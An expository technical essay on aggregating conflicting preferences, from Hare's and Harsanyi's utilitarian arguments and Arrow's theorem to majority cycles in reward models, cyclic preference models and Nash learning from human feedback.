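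Daniel Elstein suggested a repair closer to Hare's original. The lecturer turns each desire into a partial "ought" that applies to all three situations. He ought to cycle in so far as he wants to, and ought not to in so far as each student objects. These judgments do conflict, and weighing them gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. A partial "ought" still applies when others outweigh it, so the losing desire still counts. But Rabinowicz says he does not know what justifies turning each desire into a universal judgment before the lecturer has weighed them.

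Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap. On his view, someone who imagines being the owner imagines the same street from another point of view, so the two desires are about the same bicycle. Rabinowicz replies that this undermines the second step, because Conditional Reflection draws on people's concern for themselves in other circumstances. The driver's self-concern is for the particular person he is, so it gives him no reason to adopt somebody else's desires.

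### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. In 1955 Harsanyi derived it from premises about prospects, which are gambles that give each possible outcome a probability. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, the premises are:

- **Individual rationality.** For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. It covers every pair of prospects and contains no cycles. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which is better. And no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.
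- **Collective rationality.** The moral ranking of prospects, as better or worse overall, satisfies the same axioms.
- **Ex-ante Pareto.** If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that the value of a prospect p is a weighted sum of expected utilities:

$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}_p[u_i], \qquad a_i > 0$$

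where u_i is person i's utility and a_i is that person's weight.

Two people are enough to show why. Ann and Bob are sharing out fruit. For both of them a banana is the best outcome, with utility 1, and a coconut the worst, with utility 0. Ann gets utility s from an apple and Bob gets t from a strawberry. Write W(s, t) for the value of giving them these two fruits, and set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two lotteries:

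- In the first, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry, or both get coconuts.
- In the second, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut, or Bob gets the strawberry and Ann a coconut.

In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Their expected values must therefore match:

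$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(s,t) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(s,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,t)$$

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(s, t) = W(s, 0) + W(0, t), and the value splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. Next, suppose Bob has a coconut whatever happens. By the definition of her utility scale, an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a probability s of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Ex-ante Pareto then gives W(s, 0) = s × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives

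$$W(s,t) = s\,W(1,0) + t\,W(0,1)$$

which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 against the premise that the moral ranking must satisfy the expected utility axioms. If two drivers have equal claims to one parking space, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but the two options are equally good under the formula. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, also reports an objection to ex-ante Pareto from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. Two drivers may both want to race for the space because each is sure of winning, so their agreement depends on one of them being mistaken.

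### What the utilities measure

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilities in the theorem come from how prospects rank, and they need not measure how well off someone is. Suppose, following Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, that a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One option gives two people five units of well-being each, and another gives one of them ten and the other none. A utilitarian who adds up well-being finds the options equal. Harsanyi's formula adds up the square roots, which gives the equal split a higher total, about 4.5 against 3.2. The theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

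*Harsanyi's trick* makes a similar point about travel packages. Remoteness could be measured in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, and the value of a trip cannot be linear in both. A theorem that seems to prove that value is linear in "remoteness" does not show which scale is right.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would act exactly like a utilitarian while refusing to use the word, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was still right. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. Everyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume. She argues that the early utilitarians similarly didn't specify what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice another. Harsanyi's utilities are one permissible way to define this, and on that reading his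 conclusion is true.

This defence makes the conclusion safer but less informative. A prioritarian can define well-being differently and describe the same choices as giving priority to the worse off. The ranking of policies stays the same, and the disagreement about how much to favour the worse off becomes one about how risk-averse people should be for their own sake. Utilitarianism in the ordinary sense would follow if a sure level of well-being were exactly as good for someone as an even chance of twice that level or zero. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this seems implausible at first but argue for it indirectly.

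According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who worked with utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

Greaves accepts that the weights raise a separate difficulty. The theorem proves that some set of positive weights exists but doesn't determine them. Suppose moving the bicycle raises the driver's utility by 4 and lowers the owner's by 3, each measured on a separate scale. The driver should move it if the weights are equal, but not if the owner's weight is twice his own. To fix the weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying this principle requires knowing when two people are equally well off.

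Harsanyi thought an observer could find out by imagining being each person in turn, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. This is Hare's second step, used here to measure. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, considers this reliance on empathy problematic. One difficulty is that an observer who takes on all of the owner's tastes has none of her own left for comparing the owner's life with the driver's.

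### Whether people can be added together

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. Hare's argument openly makes this extension. When the driver moves his own bicycle, he bears the nuisance and gets the benefit, but when he moves someone else's, the owner bears the nuisance and gets nothing in return. The nuisance and the benefit are the same size in both cases, but for Rawls it matters morally that in the second they fall on different people.

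The stakes in the bicycle case are small, but summing desires in the same way would also justify imposing a loss of 50 on one person to give a hundred others a gain of 1 each. A person might reasonably accept a painful operation for the sake of many small pleasures later, but it does not follow that others may impose that pain on her for the sake of their own pleasures.

Utilitarians reply that summing respects individuals because it gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. They can add that Harsanyi starts from what is good for each person and never merges people into one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe ex-ante Pareto as an expression of ethical individualism, since it leaves no room for interests of the state beyond those of its members.

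In the first of the two fruit lotteries, Ann and Bob either both do well or both get coconuts. In the second, one of them always does well while the other gets a coconut. Each faces the same odds in both lotteries, so Harsanyi counts them as equally good. Someone who cares about equality between people will prefer the first, and can reject ex-ante Pareto for that reason. Harsanyi's theorem assumes ex-ante Pareto, so it gives that person no reason to accept its conclusion. Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would choose principles that protected the worst off, rather than gamble on a high average.

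### Desires that might not count

Suppose the owner never rides the bicycle and leaves it there because he enjoys watching drivers fail to park. A simple sum would count this desire in full. Harsanyi would exclude it, along with other desires that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill cannot require anyone to help a person hurt someone else.

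According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead separated personal preferences, about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He wanted to leave out the external ones to avoid double counting. If ten friends of the driver all want him to have the space, a simple sum counts his interest eleven times, and the bicycle's owner loses because he is less popular.

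Dworkin's rule excludes kind desires as well as cruel ones, since a mother's wish for her son to recover is also external. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, treats parents' concern for their children as a desire in its own right and not just a way of pleasing themselves, so excluding it would leave out much of what people care about. The line between personal and external preferences is also hard to draw. A man who wants to eat in a restaurant without foreigners has a preference about where he eats, but it depends entirely on a prejudice about others. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, puts such preferences in a separate category.

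Hare preferred to count cruel desires by their strength, like any others. He thought that the victims' suffering would outweigh these desires in realistic cases, and that it is good for people to raise their children to condemn cruelty without first adding up the desires involved. This approach avoids judging desires by their content, but it makes the wrongness of cruelty depend on how many people enjoy it and how much.

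Harsanyi excludes some desires for the sake of the person who has them. In one of his examples, a man with pneumonia asks for one medicine because he wrongly believes it is the best, when another would cure him. Harsanyi counts the preference the man would have if he knew the facts. He also discounts preferences people have talked themselves into because having them seems sophisticated.

Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences would be especially awkward for a reward model. A paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question has a preference about what somebody else receives. Unless she is estimating what the stranger would want, most of her choices count as external. A developer who followed Dworkin strictly would have to throw away much of the data.

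### What summing would require of a reward model

Hare's and Harsanyi's theories resolve a conflict in favour of the stronger desire but still count the weaker one as a loss. If the driver's desire has strength 4 and the owner's has strength 3, the driver should move the bicycle, for a total gain of 1. Now suppose there is also a space round the corner that is worth 3 to the driver and inconveniences nobody. He should park there instead, even though he likes it less, because the total gain is 3. A record showing only that the driver won the first dispute would give him no reason to go round the corner.

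In the terms used here, a system preserves the conflict if it stores the strengths of the two desires separately. Storing only their sum resolves the conflict, because a gain of 1 could also come from a driver who barely wants the space and an owner who doesn't care, and then there would be nobody to apologise to. Hare discussed the regret of a father who has promised his children a picnic but shows a visiting friend round the Oxford colleges instead. He thought such regret was a sign of good upbringing and did not take it to show that the father had chosen wrongly.

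To apply either theory, a reward model would need strengths of desire that are comparable between people, and ordinary comparisons don't record strength. Developers could ask raters about gambles, such as whether they would take a 70% chance of their favourite answer over the certainty of their second choice. That would give each rater a utility scale of the kind Harsanyi used, but the zero and the unit of each scale would still be arbitrary. Developers could try to treat raters equally by scoring each one's best option 1 and worst option 0. But when two people disagree about two options, this always produces a tie, so it couldn't settle the dispute between the driver and the owner, however little one of them cared.

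Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list other ways to put numbers on well-being, each of which relies on an assumption. One measures a person's large benefit by how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match it, which assumes that benefits can be summed across people. Another counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which assumes that well-being is pleasure. Under this measure, people who notice finer differences gain more from the same improvement.

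A developer who fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater and summed the rewards would face a similar problem. The size of each rater's reward gaps would depend on how consistently that rater chose, so a careful rater who slightly prefers short answers could outweigh a tired one who badly needs the long answer but sometimes clicks the wrong button.

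## Three consistent raters whose majority preference forms a cycle

Summing desires requires knowing how strong they are, and ordinary comparisons record only which answer each rater prefers. A developer could instead let the majority settle each pair, but the results may not produce a ranking, even when every rater is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

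Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup to cook tonight, and three raters compare three recipes.

| Recipe | Time | Cost | Flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | £6 | Good |
| B | 30 minutes | £2 | Plain |
| C | 60 minutes | £4 | Excellent |

The first rater is in a hurry and ranks the recipes A, B, C. The second is short of money and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares most about flavour and ranks them C, A, B. The first and third raters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

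To reproduce a two-to-one vote, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three votes require

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log 2,\qquad r(B)-r(C)=\log 2,\qquad r(C)-r(A)=\log 2$$

Adding the three equations cancels every reward on the left, leaving 0, but the right side sums to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. So no three numbers can satisfy all of them.

The best fit gives all three recipes the same reward. Each recipe wins two thirds of the votes against one alternative and one third against the other, so all three have a Borda score of one half, and the fit ranks recipes by Borda score. Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting still gives equal rewards, because each recipe then beats one alternative and loses to the other. With equal rewards, the model predicts an even split on every pair, so its average loss is 0.693 per comparison. A model that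 predicted the true two-to-one splits would have an average loss of 0.637.

Three raters who were indifferent among the recipes would produce the same reward model. Training the policy on this reward model changes nothing, because equal rewards multiply each recipe's starting probability by the same factor, whatever the value of β. If the language model tended to suggest A before training, it will still tend to suggest A afterward.

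A tie is arguably right if the three raters care equally, since each recipe is one person's first choice, another's second and another's third. But the reward model doesn't capture why the raters disagreed. A user who mentions that she has £3 until Friday should get recipe B, and equal rewards don't train the policy to favour it.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is not the only method that runs into trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

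- The rule produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of C.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority voting meets the last three but fails the first, as the soup recipes show. A Bradley–Terry fit always produces a ranking without cycles, but it fails the third condition. In the earlier example of red wine on a wool jumper, removing an answer nobody would use changed which of the other two ranked first.

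Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible group, while the soup recipes involve a single set of votes that no rewards can match. If all three raters had ranked the recipes A, B, C, a reward model could have matched every vote, though the rule used to fit it would still break one of Arrow's conditions for some other group. A table of the three vote shares describes the cycle perfectly, and it doesn't contradict Arrow because it isn't a ranking. Harsanyi's weighted sum also falls outside the theorem because it uses strengths of preference that are comparable between people, while Arrow's rules use only rankings.

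### When a reward model can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give the higher reward to the winner of each pairwise vote, which is easier than matching the exact vote shares. They prove that when no votes are tied, some reward model meets this requirement if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

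Rewards can't match a cycle because they would have to fall at every step and still end up where they started. If there is no cycle, rewards can match the majority preference. To assign them, we start from any answer and keep moving to one that beats it. We can never return to an earlier answer, since that would complete a cycle, so we must stop at an answer that nothing beats. We give that answer the highest reward, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

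Rewards can pass this test more often than they can match the shares, though a Bradley–Terry fit can still fail it, as it did with the wool jumper. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry rewards reproduce the shares exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. In one of its examples, about 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, because A beats both B and C. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which sum to 2, so no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce the shares.

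### Why cycles become almost certain in theory

Liu and colleagues estimate that if a population is divided at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters each pick a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

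Three people can rank three answers in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 if all combinations are equally likely. If 300 answers are split into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Cycles can also run across groups, so the chance of at least one cycle among the 300 answers is above 99.7%.

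Liu and colleagues extend the result to a more realistic model in which some answers are better than others. Better answers have higher weights, and each rater ranks the answers by drawing them one at a time, with higher-weighted answers more likely to be drawn early. Cycles still become almost certain, provided the weights stay between fixed limits.

This second result is weaker evidence about human preferences than it first appears. In that model, the chance that a rater puts answer y above answer z is

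$$\frac{\lambda_y}{\lambda_y+\lambda_z}$$

where λ is an answer's weight. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, with log λ as the reward. A reward model could therefore fit the whole population of such raters perfectly. The cycles appear because only a few raters vote, and by chance their votes on some pairs go against the population's. The theorem shows that a small panel's majority votes on a long list of answers will almost certainly contain a cycle, even if the population behind the panel has none.

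The model also assumes that raters differ only by chance, but real disagreements have causes. Some causes prevent cycles. If raters disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, an odd number of raters can never produce a majority cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed this in 1948. Other causes make cycles persist. If a third of the public is in a hurry, a third is short of money and a third cares about flavour, asking a million people about the soups will not remove the cycle.

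Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the same random-ranking models, the chance that any answer beats all the others shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. This result matters because a cycle only among the worst answers would not matter much, since a trained policy rarely writes them. They acknowledge that in practice people usually rank only a few answers and developers stop training before the policy settles on a single one.

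### How the representation changes the conflict

These results assume a fixed list of answers, each with its own reward. A real reward model first converts an answer into a set of numbers, called its representation, and then computes the reward from that representation. Two answers with the same representation must therefore get the same reward.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how this affects the fit. They compare a reward model's loss, L(r), with the lowest loss that any model could reach by predicting the pooled preferences perfectly, L*. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

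$$L(r)-L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

Here p̄ is the share of raters who prefer one answer to another, p̃ is the average of that share over all pairs with the same representation, and Δr is the reward gap. The first part measures the information that the representation discards. The second measures how far the rewards are from matching the preferences that remain, and even the best rewards cannot reduce it to zero when those preferences are cyclic.

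Suppose the representation records only that each answer is a soup recipe. All three answers then look the same, so p̃ is one half for every pair. The first part of the loss is about 0.057 per comparison and the second is zero. Now suppose the representation also records time, cost and flavour. It discards nothing, so the first part is zero, but the full cycle is now visible and no rewards can fit it, so the second part is 0.057. The total is the same in both cases, but the conflict is counted first as missing information and then as disagreement that no score can fit.

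Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a richer representation lowers a bound on the loss from discarded information and raises a bound on the loss from disagreement that cannot be fitted. They tested this on three sets of human judgments: Jester, in which people rate jokes; Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which people compare chatbots' answers in short conversations. In all three, the first loss fell and the second rose as the representation grew. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size, and they conclude that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one.

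Cycles alone cannot explain that conclusion. If a larger representation keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, as Dong and colleagues assume, the reward model can give the same rewards as before without using the new distinctions. Its lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons therefore cannot be higher. When the measured total does rise, the fitted rewards must not be the best available, perhaps because the fitting was imperfect. A developer who sees more disagreement that the rewards cannot fit after enlarging a representation may have uncovered a conflict that was already there, and has not necessarily made the model worse.

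Training the representation and the rewards together may not produce the best balance either. In an experiment on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting rewards and shifting the answers towards high-scoring ones, and the total loss rose.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A developer can also stop requiring a single number per answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each answer one or more pairs of numbers. With one pair (a, b) per answer, the log-odds that people prefer y to z are

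$$s(y \succ z) = a_y b_z - a_z b_y$$

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a difference between two rewards, so Bradley–Terry is a special case.

Each answer's pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. An answer beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. If the arrows for A, B and C are about 0.89 long and a third of a turn apart, in that order anticlockwise, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by log-odds of exactly log 2. These six numbers reproduce all three votes, which no three rewards, one per answer, could do.

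Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough pairs per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. It also needs little compute, because it processes each answer once. Models that read two answers side by side can represent cycles too, but they have to process 4,950 pairs of answers to compare 100 answers with each other.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a data set of answers rated on several criteria. Their model predicted these preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Because the cycles were constructed for the test, this shows only that the model can learn cycles when they are present.

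Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the design. Suppose recipe D is quick, cheap and delicious, and all three raters prefer it to A, B and C. With one pair of numbers per answer, D can beat the other three only if their arrows all lie within the same half-turn. Arrows that form a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so D cannot beat all three. Using more pairs helps, but they prove that for any fixed number of pairs, there is some cycle for which no answer can beat every member.

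Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

$$s(y \succ z) = r(y) - r(z) + c(y,z)$$

where c is a score of the kind Zhang and colleagues use. D gets a high reward, and c handles the cycle among the others. Huang and colleagues compared the models on RewardBench 2, which asks a preference model to pick the best of several answers to questions about facts, mathematics, safety and other subjects. They built each model on two small language models.

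| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General, one pair per answer | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General, two pairs per answer | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, one pair and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, two pairs and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The general model had no consistent advantage over Bradley–Terry. The hybrid beat the best of the other models by 1.23 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. For comparison, removing the limit on vector length raised the larger hybrid's score on Llama by 0.58 points. Most of the benchmark's questions have better and worse answers that don't depend on taste, so the hybrid's gains may have little to do with cycles.

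The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues used the preference models to train chatbots. With preference models built on Gemma, the chatbot's win rate on a set of hard prompts was 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, 42.1% for the general model and 46.8% for the hybrid. But the hybrid's figure also reflects a new training schedule, which emphasises the ordinary rewards at first and gradually adds the cyclic part. A GPT model judged the answers, so the win rates don't directly show whether people with conflicting preferences were better served.

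A preference model that represents the cycle preserves the conflict, but the chatbot still has to suggest a soup. It could choose among A, B and C by lottery.

### How common cycles are

Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, counted cycles of three in data from elections, joke ratings and a video game. The table shows their counts alongside the number of possible triples in each dataset. If a coin toss decided the winner of every pair, 25% of triples would be cyclic.

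| Data | Options | Possible triples | Cyclic triples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven elections, combined | 10 to 16 each | 1,757 | 29 | 1.7% |
| Jester jokes | 100 | 161,700 | 90 | 0.06% |
| Street Fighter characters | 35 | 6,545 | 476 | 7.3% |

Three of the elections had no cycles, while one with 13 candidates had 18, or 6.3% of its triples. The highest share of cyclic triples comes from Street Fighter, a game in which one character's strengths can exploit another's weaknesses, and those cycles don't express anyone's preferences. For jokes, only about one triple in 1,800 was cyclic, and some of those cycles could depend on near-ties that more ratings would reverse.

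For AI systems, the most direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Xing analysed votes from the site and found that the log-odds of one chatbot beating another had a cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent, and that this part was larger than chance would explain. But this doesn't establish that the majority preferences formed a cycle, since the log-odds around a loop of chatbots can fail to sum to zero even when the majority preferences don't form one. The votes also compare chatbots across many prompts, so they don't show whether people's preferences among answers to a single question are cyclic.

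Xing also offers an explanation in which raters agree about which answers are better but notice some differences more easily than others. If almost everyone notices a missing unit in a recipe but few notice a wrong cooking temperature, the vote shares will not fit a single scale.

Majority votes can also form cycles when the voters are criteria rather than people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters, three at a time, to decide which language models are better. This produced at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Finding one cycle per subject is not very surprising, because there are many combinations of measures and models to search. A developer who adds up weighted rubric scores avoids these cycles.

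Using a language model as the rater may not avoid these cycles either. A model that makes the same comparisons many times can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A overall. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles as a mixture of several coherent rankings, each of which guides some of the model's choices. On this account, a single model can produce a cycle in the same way as Condorcet's three raters.

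The evidence on large groups judging general quality mostly supports the objection that cycles are too rare or too weak to be worth representing. Weak cycles also have little effect on the loss. If each vote in the soup example were 51 to 49 instead of two to one, equal rewards would increase the loss by only 0.0002 per comparison. Ordinary reward models can also misrepresent raters when there is no cycle, as they did with the wool jumper, so fixing only the cycles would not solve that problem.

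The reply is less convincing for questions where good answers differ mainly in what they prioritise. Most pairs in a large data set include a clearly worse answer, which keeps the overall rate of cycles low. After training, the policy mostly writes competent answers, so choosing between them is more like choosing between the three soups. None of these studies measures how often cycles occur among such answers. That would require many people to compare the same three or more good answers to one question, and developers who collect a single label per pair do not have that data.

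## Nash learning from human feedback and lotteries over answers

Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model and training a policy that no other policy can beat on average (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). When the pooled preferences form a cycle, this policy picks among several answers at random. Supporters argue that this preserves views that a single reward would discard.

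### A game between two policies

The preference model takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the pooled preference between them, P(y ≻ y′). Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then training it further on human comparisons. They argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which answers are in the data, because it only has to predict the preference within each pair.

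The preference model then sets the payoffs of a game. Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the chance that a person prefers its answer. The goal of training is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

If both players use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing policy if the other doesn't change. A policy playing against a copy of itself wins half the time, so no policy can guarantee winning more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee half.

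### A lottery over three soups

Suppose a large panel compares the three soup recipes. The 35% who are in a hurry rank them A, B, C. The 40% who are short of money rank them B, C, A, and the 25% who care most about flavour rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 65 to 35. The majority margins (winning share minus losing share) are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Any policy that always suggests the same soup loses to a rival that always suggests the soup that beats it in the cycle. The equilibrium policy suggests A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The table shows how each soup does against this lottery.

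| Soup | Margin against A | Margin against B | Margin against C | Expected margin against the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0 |

A rival that mixes soups gets a weighted average of these zeros, so it cannot beat the lottery. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Standard reward learning would instead give the highest reward to B, whose Borda score is 0.575, compared with 0.475 for A and 0.45 for C. A policy heavily optimized for that reward would always suggest B.

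### Training by self-play

Finding the equilibrium for three soups takes a short calculation. But a language model can write too many answers to list, so developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play. At each step, the policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the policy's answer, and this estimate is the reward.

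If the opponent is the latest copy of the policy, training can cycle. When the policy mostly suggests B, suggesting A scores highest. Once the policy has moved to A, C scores highest, and then B again. With many algorithms, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing every past version of a language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm whose opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a game that also penalises drift from the initial policy. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which is not true of a neural network.

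Related methods have produced competitive chatbots. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports results for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 2024 self-play method SPPO. The model reached a win rate of 38.77% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. This win rate measures the general quality of answers, not whether minority views survived training.

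### Maximal lotteries

The voting theorist Germain Kreweras described this equilibrium in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name "maximal lottery". A maximal lottery is a lottery over options that has a margin of at least zero against every other lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning without a drift penalty leads to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

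They use this link to argue for the method. A maximal lottery always picks the majority winner if there is one, and adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change how often other answers come up. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt showed in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Halpern and colleagues point out, though, that adding a near-duplicate can change the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original.

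Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. One population followed the pattern of the wool jumper example, in which blue was the majority winner and red had the highest Borda score. After standard training the model almost always answered red, and after self-play it almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both models answered blue. In a population with an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time. The model from standard training always answered green, because random variation in training broke the tie. These experiments confirm the theory for one prompt with three possible answers, but they don't test whether self-play finds the equilibrium among long, open-ended answers.

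### How much welfare each method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by their distortion, which is the highest welfare any permitted policy could achieve divided by the welfare of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 5 means that in some population, people get a fifth of the welfare they could have had.

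They place each rater's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater picks y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The number η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. When η is 1, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time. When η is 10, a gap of one half is enough for the rater to pick the better answer 99% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is

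$$D = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Gölz and colleagues prove that standard reward learning has a distortion greater than D and at most D² when there is no limit on drift from the starting policy.

| η | Nash learning | Standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.08 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 2.53 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | between 5.00 and 25.00 |

As η grows, the distortion of standard reward learning becomes at least about twice that of Nash learning. When the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice, Nash learning keeps the same bound, but the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with η. This happens in populations where most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting policy almost never generates. To fit those comparisons, the reward model can misrank the answers the policy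 does generate, which are rarely compared with each other. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting policy.

The proof for Nash learning takes one main step. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest welfare. Let u be a rater's utility from the equilibrium policy's answer and v the same rater's utility from the rival's answer. For utilities between 0 and 1,

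$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac{u}{4} - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

The left side averages at least zero over raters and answers, so the right side does too. The best possible welfare is therefore at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the welfare of the equilibrium policy.

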